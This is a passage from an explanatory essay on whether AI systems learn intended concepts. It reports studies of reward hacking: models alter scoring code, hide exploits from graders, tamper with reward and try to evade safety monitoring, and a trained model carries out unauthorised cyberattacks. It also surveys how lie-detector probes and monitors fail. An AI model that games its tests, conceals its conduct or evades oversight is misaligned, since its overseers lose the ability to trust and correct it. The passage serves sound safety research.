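Soares worries that people who notice only the misunderstanding will expect it to disappear as AI gets smarter. In 2023, GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't count as making them happy. But as with Hibbard's happiness detector, the concept a model uses to answer questions can differ from the one that training made it pursue. So if a model changes the tests and can also explain why nobody wanted that, it knows what people wanted, but it could still be pursuing a distorted version of "repair the program".

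### Asking the model

The AI system that steered a boat in circles around a lagoon for points had no concept of a race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts it with modern language models, which can describe the conduct their designers don't want and still engage in it. METR, which tests what AI models can do, based this mainly on OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes altered the code that scored it, or found and submitted an answer that the scoring system had already computed.

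An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30 percent of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so it wasn't simply answering "no" whenever somebody questioned its conduct.

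A correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model considered the user's intention when it acted, because the question may have prompted it to do so for the first time. METR also had OpenAI run a classifier over the reasoning o3 wrote while handling 2,752 earlier requests. The flagged cases that METR checked by hand did contain reasoning about how to exploit the task, so the exploits weren't coding accidents. But a model can plan an exploit in detail without considering whether anyone minds.

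METR then tried telling o3 more clearly what it wanted on one research task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned an exploit in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The difference, 16 runs against 19, could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't help much. Another version presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

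This experiment is weaker evidence of disregard than it seems, because a model that didn't know which methods the designer intended couldn't follow an instruction to use them. The ten "no" answers do show such knowledge, but they came from a different task. METR also notes that a model might treat some tasks as puzzles in which an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. Such a model would have the concept of cheating but be wrong about whether this user would consider its solution cheating.

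A model's actions sometimes show what it knows. In June 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked out how the system generated the answer keys to their tasks. According to the Hindustan Times, they then spent days working on a way to hide this because they were concerned that a human scorer would disqualify them. An agent that thought its method was legitimate would have had little reason to hide it.

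The same month, METR (2026) published its evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It also observed the model concealing misbehaviour, and noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

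Models made around the same time differ greatly in how often they game their tasks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. On another benchmark, CheatBench, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 percent for Grok. It seems unlikely that Grok lacks a concept of cheating that Claude has. One of the researchers behind CheatBench says a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes work, which it could hardly do if the models didn't understand it.

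In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their tendency to use them. It fine-tuned two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 kinds they hadn't seen. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5 percent. The ability to find exploits therefore can't explain why GPT-OSS used them more often.

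A low observed rate of cheating is reassuring only if the tests detect most cheating. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models could have learned to evade detection.

### Changing what the grader wants

A model that aims to pass the tests and one that aims for the grader's approval could both acknowledge that the user didn't want the exploit. We can tell them apart by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

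The researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. These described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve them or realise it is being tested.

Early attempts that taught a model only one party's wishes also failed. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts to use them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader G in conflict with another party D, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which G prefers a feature f and D prefers its opposite, and another copy on the reverse. If R is how often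 the code has the feature, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader.

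In the o3 run, the average gap in the grader's favour across 14 sets of coding tasks grew from the early stages to the late ones, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

The researchers then moved from quotation marks to a more serious test, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

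| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model following the rule "the tests pass" would have broken the promise in both conditions, so that rule doesn't explain the late result. A missing concept of promising doesn't explain it either, because the late model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

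Without any invented documents, the late model broke its promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so the difference between the two sets of documents came from the ones about honesty. In the early model, both sets lowered promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

The models' written reasoning sometimes suggests the same thing. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues chose for its clarity, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The late model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Across tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the models reasoned openly about graders in about 30 percent of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 percent.

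They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to alter the test files. For one, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on a point of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The invented documents didn't mention test files, and the style didn't affect whether code worked, so this model had learned more than a trick for passing tests. For the other, based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, perhaps because that model had mostly learned the trick.

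The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have unintended effects on a model. The results are good evidence that this kind of training can produce reward-seeking, but they don't show how common it is in models that have also had safety training. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

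### Why training might favour the grader

Rewarding a model may not make it seek reward. Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that trained agents don't generally optimise for reward itself. Redwood Research gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is nearby. If grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens that circuit, which needn't represent reward. An AI motivated by reward would earn the same amount in a room full of trash, but it would grab the trash because it predicted that doing so would be rewarded.

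A trait can nevertheless spread without earning anything itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection. In a simple version, let p_i be the share of outputs of type i, r_i their reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose training changes each share at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄). If z_i is how strongly type i shows some trait, the average level of the trait changes at the rate

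Σ p_i(r_i − r̄)z_i = Cov(r, z),

which is the covariance between reward and the trait. For example, suppose a model discusses its grader in 10 percent of attempts, and these succeed 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so discussing the grader becomes more common. This happens even if it contributes nothing to success and only tends to accompany more careful work.

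In a small simulation in the same paper, a trait that had no effect on the reward became more common during training when it was positively correlated with the quality of an action, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no output showed at the start couldn't spread.

Training on more diverse tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in a toy model in *Physics of RL*. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, divided equally among K kinds of task. Each kind has its own useful habit, which the model uses in one in ten attempts at that kind of task. In one attempt in 1,000, whatever the task, the model considers what the grader will reward. Suppose both approaches always succeed.

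| Kinds of task | Successes for each separate habit | Successes for thinking about the grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Training reinforces thinking about the grader on every kind of task, but reinforces each habit on only one. It favours the two equally when the number of kinds of task, K, equals the number of times more common the habit is at the start, here 100. If thinking about the grader starts out ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many kinds of task for training to favour it. On logarithmic axes this boundary is a straight line, and *Physics of RL* finds roughly the same shape.

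The argument doesn't apply only to reward-seeking, though. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably carries over well between tasks too. A habit of working out what the user wants would also carry over, provided that graders reward it consistently. That habit does worse only on tasks where the grader rewards something else, and a variety of tasks then helps a model that pays attention to the grader. The o3 experiment doesn't test this part of the theory, because it compared stages of one run and didn't vary how diverse the tasks were.

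Reward-seeking is also harder to correct than running right in CoinRun. If developers move a few coins during training, an agent that only runs right loses reward. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward however the developers change the training tasks.

### From hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects of learning to hack rewards can extend beyond tasks like those in training. Models that learned to do this also misbehaved in other settings, in some conditions by deceiving people, faking agreement with their developers' aims or doing things that resembled sabotage. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that such models learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can then use this distinction in many situations.

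Inoculation prompting, telling a model during training that the exploit is permitted, can reduce the spread. According to Højmark and colleagues, it works by narrowing the difference between what the developers intend and what they reward, but it can still leave undesirable generalisation.

The effect of permission is also evidence that the model has a concept of unwanted conduct. The model can perform the same exploit and receive the same reward with or without permission, but only without it does the exploit go against the developers' wishes, much as bluffing at poker differs from lying to a customer. A model without that concept should generalise the same way in both cases.

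In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested hacking on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulations based on recent security incidents, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to obtain answers, in one case after describing the target as real. The version from before this training never carried out such an attack. The trained model would also tamper with its own reward, and it tried to get around safety monitoring. In its reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

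Where there was no clear grader, or no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no signs that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but would help if the prompt stated that it would be graded and the set-up included a clearly visible grader.

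Adding a grader to an otherwise unchanged request tests almost directly whether a model seeks approval, and this model behaved as an approval-seeking model would. It evidently had enough of a concept of harm to refuse when nobody was grading it.

Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model became immoral in general, even naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In Anthropic's model, bad behaviour spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks but apparently no further. The experiments used different models and kinds of training, so we can't tell what determines how far misconduct spreads. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, so a model that responds to a visible grader doesn't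 necessarily care about reward in particular.

### A small, pale, stupid fellow

Stuart Armstrong has made the best recent argument that models still have trouble with concepts. In 2026, he gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of Diogenes' joke. In it, a scientist has defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. One listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that he fits the definition and it would be wrong to exclude him. Armstrong asked Claude who was correct.

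Claude agreed with the second listener. It recognised the resemblance to the story of Plato and Diogenes, and advised the objector to look for a plucked bird instead of grabbing a neighbour. It did not consider that the small, pale fellow might be a plucked bird.

Armstrong concedes that the prompt was misleading, since "fellow" often means a person, but he says that was the point. People debating a case keep checking whether the description fits the situation, and ask for details when they suspect a trick. He thinks language models are good at discussing concepts once someone has picked out the relevant features, but bad at noticing when a description omits the important ones. For example, a selective enough description can make a loving relationship sound like slavery.

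One reply to one prompt is very little evidence, and Armstrong doesn't report trying other wordings or giving the puzzle to people. Many people would surely also take "one of his fellows" to be human. A reader of his post objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas a language model gets only a few words. Armstrong answered that systems that describe scenes for a model also make mistakes, so the problem would return in another form.

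Claude's answer doesn't suggest that it lacks the concept of a human, either. It correctly said that a small, pale, slow-witted man is human. It also explained that we are more confident that such a man is human than we are in any definition, so a definition that excluded him would be wrong. Armstrong gives a similar account of why people reject a rule that conflicts with the intended category.

There is a strong case that current models have most everyday concepts, since they usually judge new examples sensibly, as Turner found with the smiley faces. Armstrong replies that engineers patch each failure with new data, and then a new failure appears elsewhere. He admits that both sides can read this record as support for their view. But when a model alters its own tests, the relevant concepts are ordinary ones like cheating and keeping a promise, and the evidence mostly suggests that the model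 has these concepts and disregards them.

Armstrong's worry may still apply to the tasks on which o3's responses maintained that its exploit was what the user wanted. A model often evaluates its conduct from its own account of what it did. If that account describes returning a stored answer as avoiding a compute-intensive calculation, the model could have an adequate concept of cheating and still fail to apply it.

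## How can one test which of the two a system has learned?

A model that can explain what cheating is may still misjudge its own conduct, so its answers about cheating don't show which rule it follows. A high score on held-out examples doesn't show this either, because the model would label those examples the same way whether it had learned the intended category or an alternative.

Suppose we think a classifier is equally likely to have learned "dog" or "small and black", and that on 5 percent of pictures it would depart at random from the rule it learned. Both rules predict the same answer on an ordinary picture, so even 10,000 such results leave the odds at 1 to 1. If we then show it a white poodle and it answers "dog", the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the "dog" rule, because that answer had a 95 percent chance under the first rule and a 5 percent chance under the second. Two more conflict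 cases with the same outcome bring the odds to 6,859 to 1, if the departures are independent. Moving the coin in CoinRun was informative because it also made the two candidate rules predict different behaviour.

### Pigeons, monkeys and ants

Psychologists met this problem long before there were neural networks to test. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph contained people. The birds learned this quickly, according to a summary by Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), and also responded correctly to new pictures. Weisman and Spetch note in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects* that the pigeons did so whatever the people were wearing and wherever they stood in the picture.

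But the new pictures were of the same general kind as the old, so this was only a held-out test.

Later work gave several reasons for doubt. Chase and Heinemann, in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*, describe pigeons that learned to tell apart 160 pairs of slides, sorted arbitrarily into "peck" and "don't peck", and could still do it two years later. A bird with such a memory might judge a new picture by its resemblance to ones it remembers. In some experiments the background influenced the birds' pecking more than the intended category did, although in at least one later test some pigeons still recognised people against backgrounds they knew from pictures without people. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) tested pigeons on chimeras, which combine parts of different animals, and concluded that the birds probably reduce such tasks to a few visual features.

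Weisman and Spetch even doubt that the birds see people in the pictures. Photographs suit human eyes, which have three types of colour-sensitive cell, whereas birds' eyes have at least four. In one study, pigeons learned to tell male from female model faces by surface texture but not by shape.

Monkeys do well on the same kind of task. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)* (D'Amato and Van Sant, 1988), seven monkeys trained on between 20 and 100 examples sorted new slides of people correctly at first sight. However, D'Amato and Van Sant conceded that their experiments couldn't show whether the monkeys had learned the concept of a person or were generalising from similar appearance.

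In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), philosopher Colin Allen and zoologist Marc Hauser argue that sorting examples from non-examples isn't enough to show that an animal has a concept if the concept involves more than appearance, as "person" does but "red" perhaps does not. Somebody could learn to pick distributors out of a pile of car parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor does. Their best example is an ant that carries dead nestmates to a refuse pile. The ants identify corpses by chemicals such as oleic acid, which in a normal nest come only from corpses. When researchers daubed oleic acid on living ants, their nestmates carried them off too.

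The daubed ant is the conflict case that shows this is a distinction in Armstrong's sense. Allen and Hauser say that the ants can recognise dead ants but can't recognise them *as* dead.

Allen and Hauser suggest looking for an animal that revises what it counts as evidence. People once took a missing pulse to mean death, but stopped doing so when resuscitation became possible. An ant that had the concept of death would presumably stop treating the smell as a sign of death after seeing a few supposed corpses walk back. They also propose playing a recorded distress call to a vervet monkey whose infant has died. If she normally looks towards such calls but ignores this one, she may have used what she saw of the death to change her response to a sound. The result would still be ambiguous, since she might not have heard the call.

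### Shape against texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues built conflict cases for image classifiers by giving an object of one category the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The usual score is the shape bias,

N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images the network classifies by their shape and N_texture is the number it classifies by their texture. People mostly go by shape. A standard ResNet-50 picks the texture in 70 to 80 percent of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

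In newer results, whether a network relies on texture or shape depends on how it was trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still rely mainly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also reports a shift towards shape, in networks whose training was modelled on how human sight develops.

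The score is easy to misread, though, because it leaves out images that the network classifies by neither shape nor texture. Say a network classifies 200 of 1,000 conflict images by shape, 600 by texture and 200 as something else. Its shape bias is 25 percent. If we remove the background texture, it might classify only 200 by texture and 600 as something else. Its shape bias is now 50 percent, although it recognises no more shapes than before. *Visual Anagrams* reports that the scores of real networks rose in the same way when researchers removed background texture and left the shapes alone. The images can also be flawed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the "texture" in some of them carries visible outlines from the object it came from, so a network that answers with the texture category may be responding to shape.

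Showing a network an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin tests which cue it follows when the two disagree. But the image isn't clearly a picture of either animal, and a network could pass the test by switching to another incomplete rule, such as "has a cat's outline".

### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner test is a minimal edit, which changes only the intended feature. If the answer changes too, the feature, or something else the edit introduced, must have caused the change. Pigeons have passed a version of this test using pairs of pictures that were identical except that one contained a person. To test the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, we could replace the husky in a photograph with a wolf and leave the snow unchanged.

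In practice it is hard to change only one thing. A wolf pasted into another picture may have a detectable edge around it, and making a rude reply polite changes its words and probably its length.

Passing any behavioural test shows only that a system agrees with the intended category on the conflict cases somebody thought to build. Each case eliminates only the rules that would give a different answer from the system's, and some of the remaining rules may be hard to imagine. The maze agents that looked for brightness in the green channel, for example, would have passed any test designed around people's idea of colour.

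### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can look inside the network instead of building more test cases in which the two conflict. As a language model processes text, each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is trained to predict some property, such as truth, from those numbers.

To train one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and record the activations h at one layer. They then fit a weight for every number in the list, so that

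σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. (σ is the function that turned differences between reward scores into probabilities, and b is a constant.) The model itself stays unchanged.

A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it too can learn the wrong rule. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 3 if the statement follows the user's instructions and −3 if it doesn't. In the training data, all the true statements follow instructions and all the false ones break them. A standard probe, which favours small weights, will weight the two activations in the ratio 1 to 3. A true statement that breaks the instructions then scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, and a false statement that follows them scores 8. The probe classifies its training data perfectly but misclassifies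 every true statement that breaks the instructions and every false one that follows them, because the model's activation for instruction-following is larger than its activation for truth.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The true statement scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

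### When truth coincides with something else

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) produced this reversal in real language models. Each trial gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which an ally or a rival then asks for. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Matched trials differ only in the word "ally" or "rival", so each pair is a minimal edit.

On trials with allies, the true value and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. On trials with rivals, the truth and the required answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1.

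Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, until it lied to every rival. The probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the model's last layer. Somebody who saw only this figure might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It also had about twice as many training examples, so part of the gain could come from that.)

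High held-out accuracy does little to show which of the two a system has learned. Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one from an earlier version of the prompt and one newly trained on the current version. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The game is very simple, and its prompt contains the secret value, so the probe may have succeeded only by detecting a copy of that text. Its success does not show that the model believes the value in any richer sense.

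### Lie detectors and flat-earthers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried eight existing probes on something closer to ordinary use. They had three language models answer questions as an honest assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, the probe should rank the assistant's true answer above the character's false one.

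Most probes did fairly well at first. But every false answer came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put true and false answers after the same instruction. They also built three sets of conflict cases. In one, earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one. In another, the model played a character with a private false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the last, only the false answer was in the requested format. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]".

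The table shows AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first four are existing probes, and the last is von Klinski and colleagues' own.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood conflict | Belief conflict | Format conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
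| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, probes presented as detecting truth or honesty almost always ranked a correct answer in the wrong brackets below a wrong answer in the right brackets. Obedience and truth were correlated in their training data, much as in the model with two activations.

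Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe was also trained on questions where the instructions required the wrong answer. It was bound to do well on conflicts its designers had anticipated, so its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence than its three perfect scores. For Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three conflict tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. It must have been responding to some further property that nobody has yet identified.

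These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying in the usual sense. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's in-character statements as lies if they contradict what it says as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer can mislead users whatever the model's reason for giving it. A probe that follows the character's beliefs is wrong by that standard, though it might be right under a different definition of lying.

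### One truth or several?

Probes may transfer badly because models have no general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also tested two kinds of lying. In the first, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, they prompted the model to play a dishonest person, so the listener expects falsehoods and true statements count as lies.

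Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of example it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four. But on the two kinds of lying, they mostly did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the pretending game did worse than chance on ordinary statements, at about 0.28.

That last figure is hard to interpret because true statements count as lies in the pretending game. A probe that detected factual truth there would learn it with the sign reversed, and would then rank ordinary statements backwards. A low score could therefore mean that the probe found the right information but the labels changed meaning.

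When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of example together, it did about as well on each kind as the specialised probes did. So the activations contained a general direction that training on one kind of example had failed to find. It isn't a direction for factual truth alone, since the labels in the pretending game contradict the facts.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap in another model, Mistral Small 3.1. They trained six types of probe on one collection of lies and tested them on four others, where all six had an average AUROC below 0.5. Fresh probes, each trained and tested within one of those four collections, averaged 0.93. A probe's failure on new lies therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information, nor does the 0.93 show that it has a concept of deception, because each fresh probe could use peculiarities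 of its own collection.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, also blame poor generalization on features peculiar to one dataset. They restricted their probes to a few directions that separate honest characters from deceptive ones, which improved most transfers between datasets. They tested this only on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

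Even a probe that works in every setting may detect something the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and observing the effect. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it. The general direction can evidently be detected, but it may play no part in producing the model's answers, so a monitor that relied on it could miss a change in whatever does produce them.

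### A reporter that says what people would believe

Researchers knew which statements were true when they tested all these probes, but people might want answers from a very capable model that they can't check. They might train a "reporter", a system that reads the model's activations and answers questions about what the model knows. In the restaurant example, they could ask it whether the kitchen is clean.

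As with the agent trained to predict whether code is correct, two rules fit every example that people label correctly. The reporter could answer according to whether the kitchen is clean, or according to whether a person who saw the photograph would believe it was clean. These rules disagree when the robot has made a dirty kitchen look clean in the photograph and nobody can tell. People would label those cases "clean" too, so they can't supply the correct labels needed to distinguish the rules. Staging some tricks on purpose would help, but only with tricks that people can think of and detect.

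The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* approaches it by examining why a model predicts an observation, instead of training on more labels.

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In this example, scientists don't know the rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1 percent of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of time steps, but this happens on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider. They train a model that predicts the sensor readings well and want to use it to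 tell real gliders from other causes of the same readings.

Suppose the model works by simulating the grid. It predicts so many A–B patterns mainly because five cells sometimes start out as a glider and nothing gets in its way. To judge a new A–B pattern, one can check whether both happened in the simulation. If so, the pattern came from a glider; otherwise it was a coincidence or had some other cause, even though the sensor readings are the same.

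A full explanation of the patterns will include other causes too. Perhaps gliders explain 99.99 percent of the correlation, and the rest comes from "acorns", small patterns that grow until they set off both sensors. ARC proposes looking for any explanation that covers at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in training but doesn't cover the new case. If there is one, the new case may not be a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99 percent of the correlation, so the test flags every acorn. It should flag sensor tampering for the same reason, if tampering was rare in training.

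Goodman's puzzle applies here too. The new case may have some property that was rare in training, such as one particular distant cell being alive. "Gliders travel from A to B when that cell is dead" still explains nearly all the training data but doesn't cover the new case. Because such a property can always be found, the test would flag everything. ARC hopes to rule out such explanations because the extra condition is unnecessary, since the glider moves in the same way whether the distant cell is alive or dead.

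The test can also reject real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly produces gliders. Guns were rare in training, and the usual explanation includes how gliders form as well as how they travel, so it doesn't cover a glider from a gun. ARC suggests defining the glider as the latest common cause of both sensors firing, which would leave out how it formed. ARC isn't sure this can work, and without it the scientists would have a detector of unusual events instead of the glider detector they wanted.

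## What helps a learned concept extend as intended?

Detecting unusual events could still help an agent that then stopped or asked for advice. But an agent that treats its reward as a complete statement of what people want has no reason to do either. It acts on whatever score the reward assigns to the new situation, even if that score is arbitrary.

### The reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer expected the reward to produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so it is evidence for every goal by which that behaviour would be good.

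Let R̃ be the reward that the designer wrote, and R a reward that the designer may really have wanted. The probability that a designer who wants R would write R̃ is

P(R̃ | R) ∝ e^(βU),

where U is the average score, by R, of an agent that follows R̃ in the training environment. The number β is how good the agent assumes the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from R̃ to the probability of each R.

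In their example, a robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer's training map contains only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. U is the same whether the designer hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, because no behaviour in training involved lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava and doesn't change the robot's beliefs about it.

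Being uncertain doesn't make the robot careful, though. Suppose it loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 10 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −20, 0 or 20 points. These values average to 0, so the direct route has an expected score of −4 and the detour −10, and the robot walks into the lava. The possibilities also cancelled out for Armstrong's agent, which didn't know how its proxy differed from the true objective.

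Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible. The direct route now scores −24, and the robot takes the detour. (A planner of this kind needs a reference point, because an option that scores zero under every candidate reward looks perfectly safe. They got the best results by setting zero at the robot's average behaviour in training, so that it prefers familiar routes when in doubt.)

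In simulated grids, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. They also did better when two sensors that had always given matching readings in training gave conflicting ones. Lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and these robots went to a target that registered as the target on both.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold worth 20 points, the robot would still walk around it.

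The method also assumes that the robot can represent whatever makes the new situation different. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and saw each square only as 50 numbers. It still avoided lava fairly well if the written reward used those numbers directly. It did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava as "target".

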